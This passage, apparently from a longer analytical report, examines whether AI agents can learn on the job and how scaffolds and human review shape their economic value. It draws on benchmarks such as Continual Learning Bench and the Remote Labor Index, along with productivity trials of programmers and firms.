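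More elaborate memory software has not solved these problems. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten combinations of scaffold and memory on ten models. Adding a memory system did not reliably beat the scaffold's built-in memory, and models differed widely in how well they used the same software.

Changing the weights may still prove to be the better method. In test-time training, a model adjusts some of its weights, or an adaptive memory, using the material it is working on. Some designs combine parts that change quickly with parts that change slowly, so that new learning need not disturb what was learned earlier. Continual backpropagation resets a few little-used units during training so that the network can keep learning. The tests below use none of these methods, so they measure what agents can learn with frozen weights.

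### Separating learning from ability

A capable agent can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. To measure learning, researchers have to compare the agent with a copy that forgets everything between tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. Each field has a series of related problems with a hidden pattern that the agent can discover only through experience.

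In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have unhelpful names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that learns the conventions early needs far fewer queries later. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so the agent also has to stop relying on what is no longer true.

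The score for learning is the share of the possible improvement that experience provides:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 0.6 without experience and 0.7 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%. An agent that scores 0.8 both times is better at the work but has a gain of zero. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six fields.

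| Method | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 (automatic memory) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $8 |
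| ACE (a playbook of lessons) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. This is clearly true of ACE, but Mem0 did as well as the full history with the same model. The good results for full histories give Amodei's view some support, though even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the maximum possible improvement. That maximum is theoretical, so nobody knows how much of it a person would reach.

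The averages combine fields with very different results. Claude Code's gain was 65% in sales forecasting and 44% on the database. The best system overall learned little in poker, software engineering or the analysis of medical studies. Agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Some agents learned well while conditions stayed the same but kept almost none of the benefit when conditions changed, which would be a serious weakness in an employee.

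These results are already old for AI. In late November 2026, the public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page had no model newer than April, so it was missing models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Its best gain was 24.1%, slightly different from the figure in the paper.

How much an agent appears to learn also depends on how closely its tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary series of tasks with series built so that solutions, evidence or methods from earlier tasks would be useful later, which the ordinary series did not guarantee. The specially built series showed clear differences in how well agents with different memory designs learned new lessons. On the ordinary series and on held-out tasks, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. A real job probably contains both kinds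 of series, since monthly accounts repeat but an unusual tax dispute may not.

*Continual Learning Exam* uses more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. In one task, an engineer reviews fixes to a processor design, then diagnoses a bug, adapts the fixes, checks their security and writes a notice for customers. Agents must pass each level to reach the next. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of levels and finished 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt at each level.

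Something other than a failure to learn could explain those scores. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level would finish 24% of tasks and pass 46% of all levels, close to Opus 5's results. The exam did not include agents that forgot everything between tasks, so its results don't measure how much experience helped.

### Faster starts with similar results

The most direct evidence on newer models comes from AI research itself. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind some data. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and results from earlier problems, while another started afresh each time. Both usually had 30 minutes per problem.

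Qin and colleagues measured the final result as well as the average quality of the best solution found so far over the whole 30 minutes. If two agents both finish with 80 points, but one finds its solution after six minutes and the other after 15, the first averages 64 and the second 40.

| Model | Final score without experience | Change in final score | Change in average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
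| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 | +6.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 | +7.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 | +21.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 | +20.9 |

Experience made every agent faster, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with much better solutions. Averaged over the five agents, the advantage from experience was 24 points a quarter of the way through the allotted time and 1.2 points at the end. Most of the advantage came from producing a working solution sooner or starting with a better one. After that first solution, agents with experience improved no faster than agents without it.

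In another experiment, agents started each problem afresh but received written lessons from earlier problems. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lessons from an unrelated series improved the final results about as much as lessons from the same series, so some of the benefit may come from general advice about doing research rather than knowledge of the subject.

Qin and colleagues' study is small. They ran most comparisons only once, and a few half-hour problems are a poor substitute for six months in an office. On the artificial problems, the benefit generally grew as agents gained experience, so a longer series might show a larger one. A faster start also saves money for a firm that pays for computing time. But a steady saving in effort is far less than the transformation Patel expects from an AI that learns as people do.

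As with memory, the evidence is mixed on whether learning becomes more valuable as other skills improve. The strongest models in this experiment had little to gain in final quality because they already did well without experience. However, *ContinualSkillBench* reports that maintaining a set of reusable skills helps stronger models more reliably than weaker ones.

### Pooling what copies learn

If an AI could learn on the job, its copies could combine what they learned, an advantage no employee has. Suppose a particular accounting problem comes up once in 1,000 working days. A person might wait about four years to encounter it, but 1,000 copies working at different firms would together encounter it about once a day. If they shared the solution every night, every copy would soon have experience that a person needs years to acquire. Patel's June essay suggests that an AI that learned almost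 every job this way might become a superintelligence without further improvement in its algorithms.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* is more cautious. The first thousand copies working as consultants would learn a lot, but the millionth might see almost nothing new. If every tenfold increase in copies halved the remaining mistakes, the first thousand copies would remove 87.5% of the original mistakes, and the next 999,000 would remove only another 11%.

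Pooling also works badly for the knowledge Patel considers most neglected. A million copies at other firms cannot learn what one director likes, and firms may refuse to share what an assistant learns about their clients. If most learning at work is specific to the firm, each new assistant still has to learn it there. Pooling could be very powerful if most of it is general, but developers could then also teach much of it before release, as they already do with spreadsheets and web browsers.

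Patel doesn't expect the first company with the feature to gain a runaway lead, because rivals could try its product, work out how the feature operates and copy it. Knowledge specific to a customer might be harder to move to a rival's product. StationLM's notes on Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, an episode StationLM dates to August 2026, cite the coding tool Cursor as an example of how easily customers can now switch products. A firm would find it harder to leave an assistant that had spent a year learning its habits.

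### How suddenly the gain could come

Continual learning would cause a sudden rise in value only if it arrived at nearly full strength, at a price firms would pay, and in models whose other skills were ready. The rise would be steeper if copies could quickly share what they learned. The condition about other skills is the easiest to believe, at least for software work. It is harder to believe that continual learning will arrive at nearly full strength, because agents already learn a little from long histories and saved lessons, and these methods are improving.

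As with the office assistant's diary, a partial version of on-the-job learning would make a better one much less surprising. Suppose an assistant starts a job at a quality of 0.5 and could reach 0.9 through experience. An early version closes 10% of the remaining gap each month, so it reaches 0.69 after six months. A version that learns as fast as a good employee halves the gap each month and reaches 0.89 in the same time, so the early version already provides almost half of the better version's gain. Even if the better version came without warning, it would be at 0.7 after one month and 0.8 after two. A firm would therefore see its value grow over a few months, unless the assistant arrived with experience from other copies.

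Recent models also show that such progress can be gradual and uneven. Epoch AI has agents play the opening of a game campaign ten times in a row. When the software condenses their history, the agents can keep specific information only through notes. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable models benefited significantly from keeping more of the history before condensing it. This suggests that models differ in how well they use long experience, but benefiting from more history in a game falls well short of learning a profession.

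A jump remains more plausible if someone finds a way to update weights that takes little compute and doesn't damage old skills. The scores above don't measure how close developers are to finding such a method. It could raise a model's gain on Continual Learning Bench from a quarter of the possible improvement to most of it in one release, and copies could then share the result as easily as any other software update. Developers would still have to make the method work on the vague, delayed feedback of an ordinary office, where even a person may need months to learn what the director wants.

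## Scaffolding and tests on whole jobs

Tests of memory and learning usually measure one part of a job, while whole-job tests count only finished work that a client would accept. If skills are strongly complementary, whole-job scores should stay near zero while AI systems lack a necessary skill and rise sharply once they gain it. Scores on one such test, the Remote Labor Index, have risen sharply, but gaining a missing skill is only one possible explanation.

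### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly as freelancers. The projects include work in architecture, game development, animation and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and any input files, and has to produce the finished work. Three people compare the result with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. Work that is nearly good enough gets no credit. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

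In October 2025, Manus had the highest automation rate of six agents, at 2.5%, or six projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so they were cheaper than average. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%.

The judges also compared pairs of agents to see whose work was closer to acceptable. On the resulting scale, where professionals score 1,000, Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411. That gap means judges would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time, although the two agents' automation rates were only 1.7 percentage points apart. Newer models generally scored higher, so the agents were improving even though nearly all their work failed.

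Some failures were basic. Agents delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one angle to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work and fix mistakes, especially when the work was visual or interactive. The ability to check visual work was therefore a plausible missing piece.

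### A score that doubled

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The table shows some of the results from the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 17.9% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| Coding (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1% | 32.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |
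| Computer use (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3% | 83.5% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 73.4% | 44.8% | 64.4% | 71.0% |
| Simulated robotics (RoboDojo Sim) | 64.9% | 27.6% | 39.4% | 29.8% |

Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Its lead was much smaller on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. It scored 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is roughly four months of progress.

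Both results can be true without a missing piece. Under Epoch AI's formula, a test score follows an S-shaped curve as general ability rises, climbing fastest in the middle. GPT-5 is at 150 on the index and scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, while GPT-6 Astra is at 169 and scored 20.8%. A curve through those two points predicts 35% for a model at 174, so ordinary progress would explain about 14 of the 20 percentage points that Fable 5.2 gained over GPT-6 Astra. The same five-point rise in general ability, starting from 150, would have added less than two percentage points.

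The prediction is rough. Mazeika and colleagues also ran GPT-5 in a different scaffold, where it scored 0.8%, and a curve based on that score predicts 40%. The difference comes from only two projects. The index scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI put the earlier model Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4, so the true gap between two models that score five points apart could be quite a bit larger or smaller.

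An S-shaped curve shows how the score rises but not why, and the multiplicative rule can produce much the same rise in more than one way. Suppose every project needs ten skills. If broad progress raises an agent's success rate at each skill from 85.5% to 91.5%, its success rate on whole projects rises from 21% to 41%. Supplying a missing piece, by raising one skill from 45% to 90% while the other nine stay the same, also doubles the success rate on whole projects, so the automation rate would look the same in both cases.

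The other tests give a few hints about which is closer. Better vision doesn't seem to explain the improvement on its own. Chart reading improved by 29 points between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but GPT-6 Astra read charts almost as well as Fable 5.2 and completed half as many projects. Among the tests in Anthropic's table, only simulated robotics showed a larger gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic also calls Fable 5.2 its best model for designing objects, and the Remote Labor Index contains a lot of design work. The improvement may have come partly from better spatial skills, though two test scores are weak evidence for that.

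The gain did not extend to every test of office work. On AA-Briefcase, which Anthropic lists as another test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% against a marking scheme and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%, but Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead when the models were ranked on a relative scale. If one new skill had greatly improved performance on office work in general, Fable 5.2 should have had a clearer lead here too.

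A change of scaffold could also have raised the score. Anthropic's table does not list the scaffold behind each Remote Labor Index result, so readers cannot separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. More computing effort is a less likely explanation for the lead, because Fable 5.2 ran at its "high" setting, which is not its highest, while the other models ran at their maximum.

Long-term memory probably contributed little, because each project comes with its own brief and files and doesn't depend on earlier work for the same client. The test also leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team. So an agent that completed every project might still be a poor employee, and adding memory to it could be very valuable.

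### What results for each project could show

Results for individual projects would distinguish a newly gained skill from broad progress better than the total would. If Fable 5.2 had gained a missing skill, the projects it newly completed would mostly be ones that need that skill, and earlier models would have done the rest of the work on them well. Broad progress would instead reduce faults in all kinds of work, including projects that judges still rejected. Researchers would need several runs of each project to tell a real change from luck.

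The published reasons for failure in 2025 are only suggestive. Mazeika and colleagues used judges' comments to label 46% of the deliverables as poor in quality, 36% as incomplete, 18% as containing corrupted files and 15% as inconsistent. These figures add up to 114%, so if every deliverable received at least one label, no more than 14% can have received two or more. A project with only one label may still have been more than one fault away from success, because "poor quality" could cover several weak skills. The judges also spent only about 11 minutes on each project and had little reason to look for other faults once they had found a serious one.

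An experiment would be more convincing than labels. Researchers could give an older model the skill they suspect it lacked, for example by having a person describe the visible faults in its drawings, and see whether it completed the same projects as Fable 5.2. They could also run both models in the same scaffold. A simpler check would be to test a third model with an index score of about 174. If it completed far fewer projects than Fable 5.2, general ability alone would not explain the doubling.

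### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured how often its researchers' coding agents finish a task without help and estimated how long each task would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026).

| Task length for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
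| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and success on the longer ones nearly tripled. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may not account for the whole increase. Two measurements also cannot show whether the increase was steady or came with a single release.

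If agents had a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, 46% success on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones. The actual figure was 35%, so length mattered less than a constant hazard rate would predict. This may be because researchers give agents only the long tasks that suit them, or because the type of task matters more than its length.

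Success rates varied by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. If a project needed one task of each kind, and the two results were independent, an agent would complete the project unaided about 20% of the time. Perfect monitoring would increase that rate only to 25%, while a 79% success rate at the coding task would increase it to 62%.

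OpenAI similarly wrote in September that a failure in any part of research can hold back the whole process, and that the tasks hardest to automate become the bottlenecks. Complementary tasks should behave this way, but that does not mean one skill is missing, because writing code to serve a model may be difficult for several reasons.

People supply much of what the agents lack. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. Yet in a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. So if agents become able to finish every task alone, their value will rise from an already high level.

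### How a scaffold joins skills

A language model on its own only produces text. It may be able to explain how to correct a spreadsheet, but it cannot open one. A scaffold gives the model tools. It lists the available commands for the model, checks the model's output for a command, runs that command and returns the result as more text. The model can then use the result to choose its next step.

Most agents work in a loop, using the result of each step to choose the next. Suppose an accounting assistant has to find out why a client's books do not balance. It writes a plan, searches the ledger, finds a payment entered twice, removes the duplicate and recalculates the total. If the books still do not balance, it keeps looking. The model may have been able to do each of these things separately when a person copied text back and forth, but the loop lets it combine them at machine speed.

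A scaffold can also send the work to a separate checker, which may be an ordinary program or another copy of the model that has not seen the first copy's reasoning. The benefit depends on how well the checker recognises bad work. Suppose a model does a task correctly half the time and gets up to three independent attempts to pass the checker. If the checker passes all correct work and only 10% of faulty work, the agent delivers a correct result 83% of the time. If the checker passes half of the faulty work, this falls to 66%.

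A scaffold can therefore use a model's existing ability to check its work to get more of that work finished, but it cannot make up for checks that neither the model nor any available program can do. Programs can test code, but they cannot check a logo or an animation as reliably, so agents on the Remote Labor Index had less help with the kind of checking they were worst at.

### The same model in different scaffolds

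If developers could gain a lot of value by joining existing skills, changing the scaffold around a fixed model should sometimes cause a jump in performance. The test of GPT-5 on the Remote Labor Index compared a scaffold in which the model typed commands with one in which it operated a computer through the screen, as a person does. GPT-5 completed about four of 240 projects with the first and about two with the second. The two were only five points apart on the scale for comparing agents' work, so the choice of scaffold made little difference to the quality of the work.

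Even so, the result shows that more access does not always help. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models at the time could not yet take full advantage of screen access, which should help with the many design programs built for people who point and click. A scaffold that did not help GPT-5 could become valuable when a later model learned to use a screen well, and most of the software would already be in place.

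In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) compared two ways of organising GPT-4o-mini, a small model. In one, several copies each did a different task, such as breaking a maths problem into steps, solving it or checking the answer. In the other, a single copy did all of this in one response.

| Test | Team | Single agent | Reduction in text processed |
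|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 94% | 92% | 56% |
| Programming | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 84% | 88% | 58% |

The single agent was about as accurate as the team and took half as long. Reorganising the work saved time but did not give the model any new ability. However, the model already scored close to the maximum, and the programming test checked only whether the code was syntactically valid, so a harder test might have favoured the team.

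Elsewhere, scaffolds have made a much larger difference. Agents began to win at Slay the Spire 2 when researchers reorganised the information given to them, and Zhang and colleagues' scaffold let a model handle tasks many times longer than those in its training. In both cases the model had trouble with a long and badly organised context, which software can fix. How much a new scaffold helps seems to depend on whether this is the model's main weakness.

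### Choosing among similar skills

Developers can also give an agent written instructions for particular jobs, which Li and some AI companies call "skills". An accounting firm might write one set for matching invoices to payments and another for checking a supplier's statement. The agent reads a short description of each and picks the one it needs. Skills are easy to add, so a library of them can grow quickly, and the agent's ability to choose the right one may then become the bottleneck.

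Li tested this in January 2026 with libraries of between 5 and 200 such skills. Two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, read a request and had to name the right one. Accuracy stayed above 90% with up to 20 skills but fell to about 20% with 200. Li describes the results with this formula:

accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

N is the number of skills in the library, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ sets how steep the fall is. For GPT-4o-mini, α is about 0.97, κ is 91.8 and γ is 1.72. These values give 90% accuracy with 20 skills, 72% with 50, 45% with 100 and 20% with 200. Li calls this a phase transition, but accuracy declines over a tenfold increase in library size, so a firm that kept adding instructions would have time to notice.

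Similarity between skills caused more of the errors than the size of the library. When all the skills were clearly different, both models chose correctly every time from a library of 20. Li then added similar skills, such as one for calculating an average beside one for calculating a sum. Adding one similar skill for each original lowered accuracy by 7–30%, and adding two lowered it by 17–63%. Longer instructions had no clear effect. Sorting the skills into groups, so that the agent first chose a group and then a skill within it, helped with large libraries.

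These errors multiply over a long job, as mistakes do in the O-ring theory. Contrary to the missing-piece argument, adding a skill can therefore make an agent worse if it resembles the skills the agent already has. Both models in Li's experiment are old, and current ones can probably handle larger libraries. GPT-4o handled similar skills better than the smaller model, scoring 70% against 37% in one comparison, which suggests that this bottleneck shrinks as models improve.

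### Whether coding agents released hidden value

Coding is the most prominent case in which a scaffold may have caused a jump. On one account, language models could already program well, but people had to copy code between a chat window and their own files. Tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let the models work on the files directly and run tests, and much of the value that followed came from abilities the models already had. If so, building similar software for other professions might make AI much more useful to them without any improvement in the underlying models.

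The timing does not fit this account very well. Claude Code was already in use by mid-2025, but the programmer Simon Willison places the turning point in November, with the release of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. He says they were slightly better than the previous models, but by enough to cross an "invisible capability line" beyond which many harder coding problems became possible. So the software alone had not been enough, at least for those problems.

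In Willison's own example, he used GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Codex tool to translate a program for reading web pages into another programming language in four and a half hours. Coding agents had built the original by running their work against a large public collection of tests. The better model was useful partly because it worked in a loop with tools, and the loop's usefulness depended partly on tests that people had spent years writing. One programmer's impression cannot show how much the model, the loop and the tests each contributed.

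Figures on use have the same problem. In 2026 OpenAI reported that the number of individual Codex users who were not developers had grown 137-fold since August 2025. Within OpenAI, the number of non-developers using it grew 12-fold. By May, more than 70% of all users had given it a task that would take a person over an hour. The rapid growth in users is consistent with a sudden release of value, but models, software and public awareness were all changing at once, and a count of users does not measure how much work they got done with it.

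The arrival of reasoning models provides better evidence of a connection between models and scaffolds. Epoch AI associates it with both a one-off jump in performance and improvement two to three times faster than before. One of its four measures, based on the coding test WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test allows only five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch AI suggests that such tight limits may explain the difference. If so, part of the gain from reasoning depends on a scaffold that lets the model try something, see what went wrong and try again.

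To measure how much value was hidden, researchers would have to test old and new models in both old and new scaffolds. If an early-2025 model did almost as well as a current one when given today's scaffold, the old model already had the ability and the new scaffold made it usable. If the old model still failed, and the new model did poorly in a plain chat window, the gain required both a better model and a better scaffold. The timing of the coding boom favours the second possibility. When both are needed, developers can build the scaffold before any model is ready for it, as they did with tools for operating a screen, and a modestly better model may then bring a large gain as soon as it is released.

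## How people work around what AI cannot do

People, as well as software, can supply what an AI system lacks, which is why AI Impacts expects machines to become useful before they can do a whole job. But people's time costs money, and the more their help costs, the more there is left to gain when the system no longer needs it.

### Ways to supply a missing skill

The most common workaround is for a person to review the AI's work. If an assistant can't reliably spot its own mistakes, a director can read the accounts before they go to the client. A person can also carry context between sessions, for example by telling the assistant each morning which draft the director rejected.

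If an agent is unreliable on long tasks, a person can split the work into short pieces. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on work from 44 occupations, reports that models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours, and worse as tasks got longer. An agent that has the same chance of failing in each hour it works, and a 50% chance of finishing an eight-hour job, would have a 92% chance of finishing each one-hour piece. Somebody still has to divide the job and check the pieces.

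A firm can also change the product so that it no longer requires the skill the AI is weak at. If an AI assistant misreads handwritten receipts, the firm can ask clients to enter expenses in an online form. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, found that agents wrote programs for almost every task, even visual ones such as designing a logo, and often had trouble with images. They suggest giving agents the steps a program can do easily and leaving the rest to people.

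### A ten-step job

Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which takes a person 30 minutes, so the whole job takes 300 minutes by hand. AI can do eight of the steps, and its running time is negligible. A person does the other two, checks each AI step, and redoes any that are wrong. If AI gets each step right with probability p, and a check takes c minutes and finds every error, the person's time is:

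minutes per job = 60 + 8 × [c + 30 × (1 − p)]

If AI later learns to do the last two steps equally well, the 60 disappears and the 8 becomes 10. Each cell in the table gives the person's minutes per job before and after that change.

| Minutes per check | 50% accurate | 80% accurate | 95% accurate | 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 204 → 180 | 132 → 90 | 96 → 45 | 86 → 33 |
| 10 | 260 → 250 | 188 → 160 | 152 → 115 | 142 → 103 |
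| 20 | 340 → 350 | 268 → 260 | 232 → 215 | 222 → 203 |

Each AI step saves 30p − c minutes, where p is the AI's accuracy and c is the number of minutes spent checking its work, so using AI wastes time when checking is slow and accuracy is low. Once accuracy is high, speeding up checks saves more time than reducing errors further. With ten-minute checks, raising accuracy from 95% to 99% saves about ten minutes per job, while cutting the check to three minutes saves 56 minutes.

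The first eight steps always provide 80% of the total time saved, regardless of AI's accuracy or how long checking takes. By that measure, automating the last two steps as well adds little, but it can more than double the number of jobs a person finishes in a day. A person working by hand can finish 1.6 jobs in eight hours. At 95% accuracy and three minutes per check, that rises to 5 when AI does the first eight steps and 10.7 when it does all ten. With ten-minute checks, automating the last two steps raises the number only from 3.2 to 4.2, because the person still spends most of the day checking.

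The position of the human steps also matters if, as in the model of Demirer and colleagues, one check can cover an unbroken chain of AI steps. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person 30 minutes, AI gets each step right 95% of the time, checking a chain takes ten minutes, and the person can repair a faulty step without redoing the later ones. If the person does steps nine and ten, AI's steps form one chain and the job takes 82 minutes on average. If the person does steps four and seven, AI's steps form three chains and the job takes 102. Automating every step cuts the time to 25 minutes in both cases, so filling a gap in AI's skills saves more time when the gap is in the middle of a job than when it is at the end.

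Checking an AI model's work properly can take a long time. On the *GDPval* tasks, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do the work themselves and 109 to assess a model's version. *GDPval* estimates the effect of trying a model once and redoing the whole task by hand if its version is not better than a human expert's. GPT-4o's version was better 12.5% of the time, and using it would slow experts to 0.87 times their normal speed. GPT-5's was better 39% of the time and would make them 1.12 times as fast. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that many of the rejected versions might need only small repairs. But even if no version needed repairs, the time spent on review would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times.

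Developers can reduce the burden of review by making AI's work easier to check. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which examines AI in regulated firms, people must review everything a tool produces if it gives no sign of how confident it is. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share needing review to 49%. Having the tool verify its own work as well cut the share to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long and let through more errors than the target allowed.

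### Studies of people working with AI

In the first half of 2025, checking AI's output seems to have used up much of the time that AI saved a group of expert programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR, in which 16 programmers did 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

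The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Reviewing and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time, and waiting for it took another 4%. On a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that is roughly 11 minutes of review and cleanup and 5 minutes of waiting.

The result is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Lijo reanalysed the data with a method better suited to so few programmers, and the range of plausible effects just included zero. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

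A follow-up by METR (2026) covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks from August 2025. Programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part.

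Whether AI saves time also depends on how people divide the work with it. Wang and colleagues recorded 48 professionals doing 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, writing and other fields, using whatever tools they liked. Those who used AI to help with steps in their usual way of working were 24.3% faster. Those who handed over whole tasks were 17.7% slower, mostly because they spent time checking and debugging. Since the workers chose how to use AI, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

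Redesigning work around AI produced better results in an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, reported in *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026). All the startups received access to leading AI models, credits to use them, and technical training. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on entrepreneurship. The first group found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

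*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one of these startups, which rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and debt collectors as a sequence of AI modules. Both groups used the same models, so the extra value came from using existing skills differently. But the top tenth of firms had the largest revenue gains, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical firm gained. Startups also have few old routines to change.

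### Where workarounds fail

Some work happens too fast for a person to help. An AI system that blocks fraudulent card payments has to decide before each payment goes through, so nobody has time to supply the judgment the system lacks. People can only set its rules beforehand and correct its mistakes later.

Other work takes too much effort to check. If the only way to verify a tax opinion is to research the law again, AI saves almost no work. A reviewer may be tempted to check less, which seems efficient as long as the errors go unnoticed. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in financial briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. The experiment does not show how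 people would behave, but firms increasingly use AI reviewers too.

Human review cannot keep up as the number of AI agents grows. A person who needs three minutes per check can make 160 checks in an eight-hour day. If that person supervises 1,000 agents that each finish ten pieces of work a day, about 98% of the work goes unchecked. Most firms are far from this, but the ratio of agent work to human work is rising. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by the people in its research organisation.

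*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Ten months after the order, both output per developer and the load on each reviewer had doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review expanded to cover 84% of changes. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes, so there was no visible collapse in quality, but that measure misses many kinds of fault.

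A person can't pass on context that nobody has put into words. The programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial reported that AI did not use important unwritten knowledge about their projects. AI also slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. An experienced accountant may know that one client's late invoices are normal and another's are a warning sign, but only think to mention it after an AI assistant has made a mistake.

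### Two explanations for slow adoption

Many firms have used AI for years without transforming their work. This may be because they are slow to reorganise, or because AI still lacks skills they need and no reorganisation can make up for that.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) supports the first explanation. In a six-month randomised experiment at 66 large firms, half of 7,137 workers got Microsoft's Copilot assistant in their email, document and meeting software. Regular users spent 31% less time on email, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. People can change how they handle email on their own, but they need colleagues to agree to change meetings. The startup experiment and the software company's results also support this explanation. At the software company, each developer's gain grew from about 50% after three months of using AI to about 100% after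 nine. But better models also arrived during those months, and the study could not separate their effect from that of practice.

Reorganising can also hurt people who already work well. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that weaker staff gained most. The AI assistant may have disrupted the best staff's efficient routine by drawing their attention away from some of the customers they were serving at the same time.

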